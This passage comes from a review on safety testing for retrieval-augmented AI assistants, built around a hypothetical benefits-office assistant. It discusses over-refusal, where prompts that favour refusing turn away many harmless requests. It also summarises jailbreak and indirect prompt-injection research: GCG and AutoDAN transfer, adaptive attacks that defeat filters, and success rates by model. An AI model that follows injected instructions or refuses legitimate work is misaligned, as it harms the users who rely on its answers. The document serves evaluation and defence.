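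Asking each question in several ways would reveal such errors, but not those that the assistant makes every time. If the manual gives an outdated deadline, for example, the assistant may repeat it for every wording and appear entirely certain. Ganesh and colleagues tried four methods that use signs of uncertainty to detect false answers. The methods distinguished stable from unstable answers more reliably than correct from incorrect ones.

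### Safety instructions and refusals

A system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote system prompts with eight priorities: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, obeying higher-level instructions, distrusting quoted text, offering safe help, and analysing harmful text without acting on it. They wrote each at three levels of clarity: a vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one gave conditions for applying it, and the clearest also included instructions for cases of doubt. They tested 13 models on the same requests under each prompt.

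If a new prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at recognising harm, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities using the share of harmful requests refused, H, and the share of harmless requests refused, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. A lower c means it refuses more readily.

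The table applies the formulas to three invented results. The d′ and c values in its first two rows are close to averages that Gupta and Tanwisuth report.

| System prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages answering | 74% | 4.0% | 2.40 | 0.55 |
| Encourages refusing | 82% | 6.7% | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| Improves recognition of harm | 82% | 4.0% | 2.65 | 0.43 |

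A test that contained only harmful requests would give the last two prompts the same score, but they would differ greatly in use. Suppose the assistant receives a million queries a year and one in a thousand is harmful. The prompt that encourages refusing would stop about 80 more harmful requests than the prompt that encourages answering, but it would also turn away about 27,000 more harmless ones. Some of the claimants turned away might miss a deadline.

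Real prompts mostly had the effect in the second row. Which behavior the prompt prioritized explained 28.6% of the variation in c but only 8.0% of the variation in d′, after allowing for the other factors. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritized refusing than under prompts that prioritized answering. Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse but did not reliably improve d′. Most of the variation in d′ came from differences between models.

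Prompts that prioritise relying on evidence are the closest to a typical RAG instruction, since they tell the model to answer only when the evidence supports the answer. Their average d′ was 2.25, against 2.46 for prompts that prioritise answering. The difference is small and its direction varied between models, but it is a reason not to assume that telling a model to stick to the evidence also helps it recognise harm.

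These tests had no retriever. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the ten open models on 850 requests under each prompt, but tested the three commercial ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30, so the figures for each commercial model are imprecise. They also counted an offer of safe help as a failure to refuse, which lowers the measured d′ of a model that responds to harmful requests with such offers. The safety prompt that Yu and colleagues gave their search agents may have restored refusals by changing c, d′ or both, but we can't tell which from refusals of harmful requests alone.

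### Instructions to trust the documents

Many RAG prompts tell the model to rely on the documents. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this instruction affects answers when a document is wrong. They took questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, then supplied a passage with one statement edited to support a particular wrong answer. A strict prompt told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. A permissive prompt let the model rely on its own knowledge when the documents contradicted it.

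They tested 15 systems on three question sets. The strict prompt made models adopt the planted answer more often in every comparison in the main results, by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average. The table gives the results for TriviaQA-RC, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement.

| Systems | Planted answer, strict prompt | Planted answer, permissive prompt | Effect of strict prompt on accuracy with correct documents |
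|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models | 21.9% | 9.8% | −0.1 points |
| Four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 37.0% | 24.5% | +0.5 points |
| Four models trained as search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% | −0.2 points |

A developer who compared the two prompts using only correct documents would have found almost no difference. The benefits assistant's clean test has the same weakness if the ten manuals are current. Adding a folder of superseded guidance could then make a previously harmless line in the prompt dangerous.

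The position of the false statement also mattered. Under the strict prompt, models adopted the planted answer in 37.0% of cases when it came at the end of the passage, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. Not every model followed this order. Changing the chunk size can move a sentence from the middle of a chunk to its end, so it could change the answer even when the model receives the same sentence.

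These results don't show that a permissive prompt is safer for the benefits office, because Zhou and colleagues measured the planted answers only on questions the model could already answer. A general-purpose model may have little information about one office's rules, or may give last year's rates. In a separate check on two small models, the strict prompt increased harmful replacements by 14.0 and 9.7 points. The check could not establish whether the strict prompt also made the models more likely to fix their own errors when given accurate documents. An and colleagues found that allowing models to use knowledge from training made almost no difference to how often they answered harmful questions, so the same instruction can affect how often a model makes false statements with little effect on how often it gives harmful help.

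### Combining pipeline stages

Developers often test improvements one at a time and then combine those that worked best. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested whether the gains add up. They considered eight stages of a RAG system, such as chunking, query rewriting and re-ranking, with two to five options for each. That makes 30,720 possible pipelines, and they estimated that testing all of them would cost about $600,000 in model calls alone.

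The researchers chose 242 pipelines using a D-optimal design, which picks the subset that gives the most precise estimates for its size, and ran 167 of them. Most of the others used an index that had shown no benefit in a separate test. Each pipeline searched the same 5,132 documents, which came from five collections in fields including medicine and finance. The researchers tested retrieval on 93 questions, and for 122 of the pipelines they also tested answers on 56 questions. GPT-5.1 both wrote the answers and scored their faithfulness, and other judges agreed only moderately with its scores.

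The basic pipeline scored 0.412 on NDCG@10, a retrieval measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. Tested separately, re-ranking raised the score by 0.084, adding a short prefix about the document to each chunk raised it by 0.062, and switching off a filter that favours variety raised it by 0.046. If these gains simply added up, the pipeline combining all three changes would score 0.604, a gain of 46.6%. Its actual gain was 17.2%, which implies a score of about 0.483.

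Levy and colleagues suggest that the techniques partly do the same job. Re-ranking already removes some of the weak results that the variety filter lets in, so switching off the filter helps less. However, the combined pipeline also changed other settings, including how it divided documents, so overlap between the three techniques can't explain the whole shortfall. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%.

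Gains in faithfulness held up better, with a predicted improvement of 28% and an actual improvement of 32%. Retrieval quality and faithfulness had almost no correlation (−0.01) across the 113 pipelines tested on both measures, so a benefits developer who chose settings by their retrieval score would have no reason to expect more faithful answers.

Adding safeguards did not always help. In one set of tests, faithfulness was highest with the checks for hallucination and answer quality switched off. When a check failed, the system revised its evidence, and in one example it discarded 14 of the 15 retrieved chunks.

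Levy and colleagues had set out three hypotheses before running the experiments, though they did not register them with an outside body. They predicted that:

- interactions between pairs of stages would explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness;
- a balanced pipeline would offer a better overall trade-off between faithfulness, speed and cost than a more elaborate one on most datasets;
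- the ranking of pipelines would change as the collection grew.

The results did not confirm the prediction about interactions. The planned analysis needed to estimate 232 quantities, but only 113 pipelines had usable data. A smaller follow-up on two stages found a statistically significant interaction (p = 0.007) that explained only about 3% of the variation. The results also did not confirm the prediction about a balanced pipeline, because the researchers ran the comparison on one mixture of questions instead of five datasets. No pipeline was best on every measure on that mixture. The large shortfall in retrieval gains comes from a different comparison, not from the planned interaction test.

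None of these experiments measured harm. The results are evidence that settings affect each other, but the benefits developer can't use them to identify which combination is unsafe.

### Larger document collections

The third prediction, about rankings, did hold. The researchers enlarged the collection in steps to 200,000 documents by adding texts that came from the same five fields but did not answer the test questions. A simpler pipeline retrieved better at 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one, which kept more chunks and divided documents by their structure, retrieved better from 25,000 onwards. At 200,000 documents, its score was 13.7% higher than the simpler pipeline's (p = 0.003).

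Levy and colleagues repeated each of the larger runs with the same 200,000 documents, so the p-value does not account for the choice of documents, and another selection could give a different gap. The ranking also depended on the questions. On the separate set used to test answers, the simpler pipeline still retrieved better at 200,000 documents, scoring 0.789 against 0.757.

Faithfulness did not steadily decline as the collection grew. Levy and colleagues think that when the right document drops out of the results, others with similar content may still support an answer. For the benefits assistant, though, last year's version of a page could replace the current one, and the answer could then be faithful to the retrieved page but wrong. Adding a large archive of letters therefore calls for a new test with questions about both the old manuals and the letters.

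### Faithfulness under two answer prompts

The wording of the answer prompt had a large effect on the faithfulness scores. With one prompt, the model had to answer in a single concise sentence, while with the other it had to cite a supporting passage for each claim and say when the documents were insufficient. On the same questions, the simpler pipeline scored 0.613 with the concise prompt and 0.774 with the citation prompt.

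Answer length accounts for part of the difference, which fell from 0.161 to 0.109 after adjusting for length. But the effect of length can go in either direction. In another test on 50 questions, asking for detail lowered faithfulness from 0.823 for short answers to 0.644, because longer answers contained more claims that could lack support.

The choice of prompt also affects the study's own comparison of complete pipelines. The elaborate pipeline scored 0.911 for faithfulness with the prompt that asked for citations, and the simpler one scored 0.739 with the concise prompt. The gap of 0.172 is about as large as the effect of the prompt alone. When both pipelines used the same prompt on a collection of 100,000 documents, the elaborate one scored higher by only 0.05 to 0.06. A benefits developer who changes the prompt and the pipeline together could easily credit the wrong change with an improvement.

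### Failures that need two settings at once

Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the benefits developer compares two prompts and two retrieval depths (the number of chunks retrieved) on a collection that includes some old guidance. The table gives invented rates of unsafe answers.

| Prompt | Five chunks | Ten chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 1% | 2% |
| Strict | 1% | 12% |

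The retriever usually finds only the current page when it returns five chunks, but often adds a superseded page when it returns ten. The permissive prompt lets the model question the superseded page, while the strict prompt doesn't. A developer who starts with the permissive prompt and five chunks, then tests the strict prompt and ten chunks separately, sees rates of 1% and 2%. They can't tell from those results that making both changes together produces a rate of 12%.

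The interaction is the difference between two differences, (12 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 10 percentage points. Levy and colleagues estimated interactions between retrieval settings this way and repeated two of the estimates on new questions. The interaction between re-ranking and the variety filter was −0.058 on the NDCG scale both times. But the interaction between re-ranking and the weight given to word matching changed from −0.110 to +0.027, so an interaction found on one set of questions may not appear on another.

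The number of combinations grows quickly. If a developer compares five sources, four prompts, three retrieval depths and three providers, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 configurations. (Depth is included because An and colleagues found more unsafe answers as they added paragraphs.) At 300 questions each, that is 54,000 runs. If an expert labels each answer in two minutes, labelling alone takes 1,800 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

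### Choosing which combinations to run

The table compares five ways to test these settings. There are 83 possible pairs of settings, such as one prompt with one provider.

| Design | Configurations | Runs | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 180 | 54,000 | All combinations | Nothing about interactions |
| One change at a time | 12 | 3,600 | 39 of the 83 pairs | Settings do not interact |
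| Pairwise | 20 | 6,000 | All 83 pairs | No failure needs three particular settings |
| Fractional, to estimate pairwise interactions | At least 56 | At least 16,800 | The size of each pairwise interaction | Interactions of three or more settings are negligible |
| Every combination, 33 questions each | 180 | 5,940 | All combinations, thinly | Failures are common enough to appear in small samples |

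A pairwise design includes every pair of settings in at least one configuration. With five sources and four prompts it needs at least 20 configurations, and 20 are enough here because the developer can arrange the depths and providers so that every pair involving them also appears. If the strict prompt with ten chunks fails with every source and provider, the design will include that failure. It will miss many failures that depend on three settings, because the 20 configurations include only 20 of the 60 combinations of source, prompt and depth.

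A fractional design also runs only some of the combinations, but the developer uses it to estimate how much each setting and each pair contributes. Estimating every pairwise interaction here means estimating 56 quantities, so it takes at least 56 configurations, and more to measure the error. Smaller fractions leave some effects impossible to separate. Suppose the developer runs only these four:

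- strict prompt, five chunks, provider A;
- permissive prompt, five chunks, provider B;
- strict prompt, ten chunks, provider B;
- permissive prompt, ten chunks, provider A.

If both configurations with provider B do badly, the provider may be the cause. But those are also the only configurations tested that pair the permissive prompt with five chunks or the strict prompt with ten, so an interaction between the prompt and the number of chunks would produce the same results. Statisticians call this aliasing. The developer can resolve the ambiguity only by testing more combinations or assuming that one explanation is false.

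Fractional designs work best for measures that vary in every configuration, such as retrieval scores. When nearly every configuration produces no unsafe answers, the results have almost no variation from which to estimate an interaction, and finding no unsafe answers is weak evidence about the combinations the developer did not test.

For rare failures, it is often better to test every configuration with fewer questions than to test some configurations with more. Suppose one source, one prompt and one depth together cause unsafe answers to 5% of questions, whichever provider runs the model. Three of the 180 configurations have that combination. If the developer asks 33 different questions in each, 99 questions test the combination, and the chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer is more than 99%. The pairwise design requires about the same amount of testing but has only a one-in-three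 chance of including the combination. However, 33 safe answers from a single configuration leave an upper bound of 8.7% on its rate of unsafe answers, so the developer would still need a larger test, with fresh questions, of the configuration they release.

Automated search can cover far more possibilities, but it is usually used to find the best pipeline. *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,080 pipelines in six fields with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates. The algorithm typically tried about 100 of them, or 0.2%. The best pipeline differed between fields and beat a basic one by 1.2% to 6.9% on a combined score for retrieval and answer quality. A developer could use the same method to look for the pipeline with the most unsafe answers. Finding an unsafe pipeline would be clear evidence of a problem, but finding none would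 not give an upper bound on the failure rate, because the algorithm doesn't choose its candidates at random.

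## Comparisons of providers and of model versions over time

The benefits developer chooses the prompt, the retriever and the number of chunks, and can keep them fixed. But the provider controls much of what happens between the finished prompt and the answer, and may change it without notice. If the office moves to a cheaper provider that offers a model of the same name, or stays with its current provider for a year, the 300 safe answers may have come from a different system than the one claimants now use.

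### Why one name can cover different services

Many providers rent out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to run. Each provider sets up the model in its own way. The table lists choices a provider makes and how each could affect the benefits assistant.

| What the provider sets or changes | Possible effect on a RAG answer |
|---|---|
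| Numerical precision: it stores the weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 | Slightly different word probabilities turn "one month" into "two months" |
| Chat template: it uses its own markers to separate instructions, documents and question | The model treats a sentence in a retrieved letter as an instruction |
| Context limit: it accepts shorter prompts than another host | The prompt loses its last lines, or the request fails |
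| Default system prompt: it adds instructions of its own | "Always give a complete answer" outweighs "say when the manual has no answer" |
| Filters: it blocks some prompts or answers | A claimant who mentions self-harm gets no answer about disability payments |
| Routing: it sends some requests to another model or host | The test questions reach one model and some claimants reach another |
| Updates: it replaces the weights or software under the same name | The model stops following a line in the prompt that it used to follow |

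Suppose a developer's prompt contains the question, then whole manuals, then a safety instruction to give no deadline unless the manuals state one. If a host cuts off the end of long prompts, the model receives the question and most of the manual text but not the instruction. Tests that retrieve only short documents would not reveal this. A host that rejects the prompt with an error is safer, because the developer can see that something went wrong.

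Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that some hosts reported success but returned an empty response or an error message instead of an answer. An automated judge could count an empty response as safe.

Providers disclose few of these choices. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested nine providers and found that only two disclosed optimisations that could change the answers. One used lower precision, and the other used semantic caching. A semantic cache reuses a stored answer when a new question resembles an earlier one, so a claimant could receive an answer based on last month's manual.

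The French state runs compar:IA, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, but it may be unable to check how those answers were produced. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA*, their account of the site, that they try to avoid models served at heavily reduced precision, but that some hosts may use 8 bits or fewer without saying so. For closed models, they can't verify whether an answer comes from the model alone or also involves routing, tools or other processing. They describe what could have affected the site's rankings but don't measure how often it did.

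### Measured differences between hosts

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 78 endpoints, each a particular version of a model at a particular provider. Nineteen of them served gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table gives the lowest and highest results among these nineteen. Context is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
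|---|---|---|---|
| Composite quality score (0–100) | 73.8 | 78.6 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition (% correct) | 41.5 | 51.0 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+, a programming test (% correct) | 80.5 | 86.2 | 5.7 |
| Longest context with at least 90% accuracy | 90,000 | 130,000 | 40,000 |

A prompt of 110,000 tokens could therefore work well on one host and poorly on another, even if neither host truncates it. The benefits assistant's five chunks are far shorter than that.

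Most of the gap in mathematics was between endpoints that ran at 8-bit precision, or carried a label such as "Turbo", and endpoints that ran at 16-bit precision. The six in the first group averaged 9.0 points lower on AIME than the thirteen in the second. There was no gap on general-knowledge tests, so a developer who compared hosts with such a test could have concluded that they were the same.

Lower precision may not be the whole cause. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models at full precision and at 8 bits. On a mathematics test, four models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points, while the small Llama-3-8B's score fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. The hosts in *Token Arena* may also have used different software or settings, and gpt-oss-120B may be more sensitive to precision than these five models.

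The *Token Arena* figures also call for caution. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the 9.5-point gap is about three questions, and the results table gives no margins of error. The paper's introduction puts the AIME gap at 12.5 points, which doesn't match the lowest and highest scores it reports. Its appendix names 21 companies as hosts of the 19 endpoints. The results are a good reason to test a new host, but they are weak evidence of how much any two hosts differ.

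Li, He and colleagues studied hosted open-weight models using data from the last quarter of 2025. Prices for popular models mostly stayed close to the official ones, while speed, context length and error handling varied much more. They estimated that choosing among hosts for each request would have cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to one model by 37.8%. But they did not check whether the answers were equally good. They also declare a conflict of interest, because they work for the company whose service supplied the data. A benefits office that saved money this way would send claimants' questions to hosts that the developer had never tested.

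### Testing whether two endpoints behave alike

Comparing answers word for word doesn't work as a test of whether two providers run the same model. Cai and colleagues switched off random word choice and sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of the same models. The hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the team's copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

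A two-sample test instead checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The benefits developer could follow the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin:

1. Choose about 25 complete prompts with the documents already in them, so that the retriever can't cause a difference.
2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from the current provider and ten from the new one, using the same settings.
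3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Shuffle the answers between the providers many times and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the providers differ.

The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers to the same prompt from the first provider, b and b′ are two from the second, and E is the average over such pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the first provider agree at 20 positions on average, two from the second at 22, and one from each at 15. Then D = 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both providers produced answers in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and D would be near 0.

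The developer's original test can't supply the first set of answers because it has only one answer per question. Calculating how much the current provider's answers normally vary requires at least two.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower precision and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family, where its power could fall to about 75%.

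Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights published by Meta, the models' developer. One host's version of Llama-3-8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers state that they did not share the results with any host before publication.)

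A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Cai and colleagues simulated a host that sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy of the model. The test flagged it about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest host. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up endpoints that secretly served a different model or version, and the test missed 18.7% of the substitutions. If the test can miss a change to one answer in five, a pass can't rule out a rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 2%.

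Newer tests cost less. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks an endpoint to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they favour when asked to choose at random, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The test uses 250 requests, costs between $0.003 and $0.048 per check, and detected most substitutions among 16 models. It can also flag an endpoint that serves the right model with different settings, and it can't distinguish this from a substitution.

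Short prompts about colours may also miss problems that only appear with long documents. The choice of prompts clearly mattered when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service, but only about 37% through each reseller. Yet a fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The equality test found no difference at any of them on mathematics problems, but flagged all three on harmful requests. A benefits developer should therefore test with real prompts from the assistant, including the longest ones.

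Hardware can provide firmer evidence of a model's identity. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced total output by less than 3% when a server handled 64 requests at once. However, the provider has to offer it, and confirming the model's identity does not show that its answers are safe.

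### Changes at a single provider

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that ChatGPT's behaviour had drifted. The models they studied are now old, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that updates still go largely unmonitored because existing checks cost too much to run regularly.

Their own method requests a single token of output and records the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. They compared the averages over time and could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not provide log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops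 a test that needs only the text of the answers.

Regular checks also produce false alarms. If the developer runs a test every month at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of at least one alarm in a year even if nothing has changed. A 1% level reduces this to 11%, but makes real changes harder to detect. An alarm is a reason to look at the answers, since a harmless change of style can also trigger one.

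Developers can avoid some changes by choosing a dated model version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", because an undated name may start to refer to a newer release. They can also keep using the same prompt, sampling settings, retriever and saved copy of the documents. The provider may still change its filters, software or hardware. Only a developer who runs an open-weight model on their own servers can keep all of these the same.

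Providers also retire models. One of the hosts that Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested in summer 2024 withdrew the service in August of that year. Retirement can affect many users, because organisations often keep older models they have already checked. For example, Li, He and colleagues saw continuing use of Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models came out. If the provider retires the benefits assistant's language model, the developer has to move to one that the original test didn't cover. If it retires the embedding model, the developer has to convert every chunk into vectors again, because vectors from two different models aren't comparable, and the retriever may then find different passages for the same questions.

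### Refusals and harm across providers

Most comparisons of hosts measure capability, speed or price. *Token Arena* has a ranking specifically for RAG, but that ranking combines speed, response time, price, quality and reliability, and gives price the most weight. The paper's published software includes tests for differences in refusals and for hidden instructions, but the paper reports no results from them.

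A search of research preprints in October 2026 found direct measurements only from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues. They sent disguised harmful requests to the official services and the three resellers, and an automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. When the disguise reversed the characters in each sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of requests through the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers. In another comparison, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official service and 0.04 through one reseller.

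The lower Gemini scores don't show that the resellers were safer. The same endpoints did badly on medical questions, so they may have been less able to decode the reversed text or give a useful harmful answer. The doubling for GPT-5-mini is a difference of 0.02, which on 100 requests could come from two harmful answers. Unofficial resellers may also behave quite differently from established hosts.

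The evidence on harm across ordinary hosts is therefore very thin, and none of it comes from a RAG system. A developer who wants to change provider can't tell from it whether safety varies between providers as much as mathematics scores do. To find out, they would have to send the same prompts, with the same documents, to both providers and label the answers for harm. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 questions at each provider.

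## Tests with attackers, and what they bound

Even 2,300 clean answers from each provider would be evidence only about how the system handles ordinary questions. An attacker chooses the input, changes it when a defence blocks it and needs to succeed only once. A low failure rate on claimants' questions therefore puts no upper bound on the failure rate under attack.

Let p(x) be the chance of an unsafe response to input x, meaning a query together with the documents that accompany it. Then

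failure rate in ordinary use = the average of p(x) over the inputs that users produce

failure rate under attack = the highest p(x) that the attacker can find

If one input in a million always leads to an unsafe answer, it adds 0.0001 percentage points to the ordinary failure rate. A test of 300 random questions has about a 0.03% chance of including that input, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

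### Who can write, who can ask and what the system can do

The benefits developer can't test against every possible attacker, so they have to decide which ones the safety claim covers and describe them in a threat model. For a retrieval system, the threat model needs to cover who can write to each source, who can send queries and what the system can do with its output.

| Part of the benefits assistant | Who controls it | What an attacker could do |
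|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit manual | The office's editors | Little, without an editor's account |
| Archive of answered letters | In part, anyone who writes to the office | Place text in another claimant's prompt |
| Web pages, if the office adds them | Anyone with a website | The same, without writing to the office |
| Query box | Any member of the public | Make many attempts to get harmful help or private details |
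| Text shown to claimants | The model | Use it to spread a false deadline or a fraudulent link |
| Emails or changes to claims, if the office adds them | The model | Trigger an action that nobody asked for |

The row on web pages describes something that already happens. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) cites a Google finding that malicious hidden instructions on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

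Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes a researcher at the security company Forcepoint who considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, and a high-impact target if it can send emails or make payments. This view underrates the risk from a system like the benefits assistant, because claimants act on what they read, and a false deadline in a summary can make someone miss their chance to appeal.

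Attacks through the query box and attacks through documents also call for different responses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a model can refuse when the user is the attacker. When the attack is in a document, the user is innocent, and the model has to ignore the hidden instruction but still use the rest of the text. An assistant that stopped whenever a letter looked suspicious could have an attack success rate of zero and be useless to claimants, so a test should measure how often the system completes the user's task as well as how often attacks succeed.

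He and colleagues also separate static attacks, which use text written in advance, from attacks that the attacker revises after seeing the system's responses. They assume the attacker knows which defence is in place. A claim that the benefits assistant resists attacks needs to specify the attacker's knowledge and the number of attempts.

### Attack prompts that fail when the documents change

An attack developed on one configuration may not work on another. An and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had full access to the model and could use the retriever, but could not alter the documents. They used two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, which search for extra text that gets a model to answer a harmful question.

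The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3. For each model, they picked 50 harmful questions that it refused both with and without documents, and ran each method five times per question. They measured success both as a share of all 250 attempts and as the share of questions on which at least one of the five attempts succeeded.

GCG and AutoDAN both had high success rates against Llama-3-8B without documents. Most of the same prompts failed once the system added documents, however many it retrieved. AutoDAN's readable prompts carried over slightly better than GCG's unreadable ones. The results for Mistral were similar, with a smaller gap.

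An and colleagues then developed attack prompts with five retrieved documents in place. The prompts had high success rates as long as the documents stayed the same. In a working system, though, the retriever searches with the whole query, including the attacker's added text, so it returned different documents and the success rate fell. The prompts still succeeded more often than prompts developed without documents, and they did best when the system retrieved the same number of documents as during development.

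The high success rate with fixed documents shows that attacks can succeed against Llama-3-8B with retrieval. Many of these attacks stopped working because the documents had changed, and an attacker who prepared for such changes might do better, so the results don't show that retrieval protects a model.

Developers often test with attacks that someone else built against a different system, because published collections are quick to run. When a transferred attack fails, the developer learns little. Suppose the attack fails 90% of the time against vulnerable systems and 99% of the time against robust ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that the system is robust by only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, whereas a success would divide them by 10.

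Fixed attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* reports tests of defences for AI agents on three sets of tasks and five models. One filter reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to 0%, but the rate rose to 28% when a language model repeatedly revised the attacks to get past it. The rate was 64% on tasks where the user had let a document decide what the agent should do.

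Training an attacker against particular models can also distort comparisons between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. It cautions against comparing models on these results, because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. A different model might resist Shade partly because Shade wasn't trained against it.

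### Recent comparisons of attack success

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models for Cisco, a vendor of AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could respond to the model's replies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against seven of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
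|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |

The single-turn results predicted the multi-turn results poorly. Nova 2 Lite had one of the highest single-turn rates but the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. The two tests used different attacks, so the extra turns can't fully explain the difference.

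Each model faced about 470 multi-turn attacks. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 would be about four percentage points. But they came from only about 97 conversations per model, and attacks in the same conversation may tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margin is probably wider. Conley and Chang also deliberately chose difficult prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates to expect in use.

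Grok's multi-turn rate was 45 points lower when reasoning was switched on, so that the model worked through a problem before answering. That comparison covers only one model, but *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), using 194,331 attacks and 31 models, also found that better reasoning improved security, while model size did not correlate with it. The benefits developer should therefore record the reasoning setting as part of the configuration and repeat the attack tests if it changes.

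Cisco's tests had no retriever, system prompt or content filter, and the attacks came from the user. Other comparisons put the attack in material that an agent reads. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models, published by the trade outlet eSecurity Planet. The method uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in success rates.

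*INFUSE* tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, with 41,824 runs that included an attack. Extra safety instructions helped most of the defences tested, although their effect on the agents' ordinary work varied between models. Safety classifiers designed for chat did poorly at detecting instructions hidden in an agent's environment. A benefits developer who relied on such a classifier to screen letters could easily miss an attack.

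Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised, you'd never know* describes a public contest with more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Gray Swan sells security testing, but it designed the contest with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the retriever. If an attacker plants a document in a source, then

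Pr[attack succeeds] = Pr[system retrieves the document] × Pr[model follows it | retrieved]

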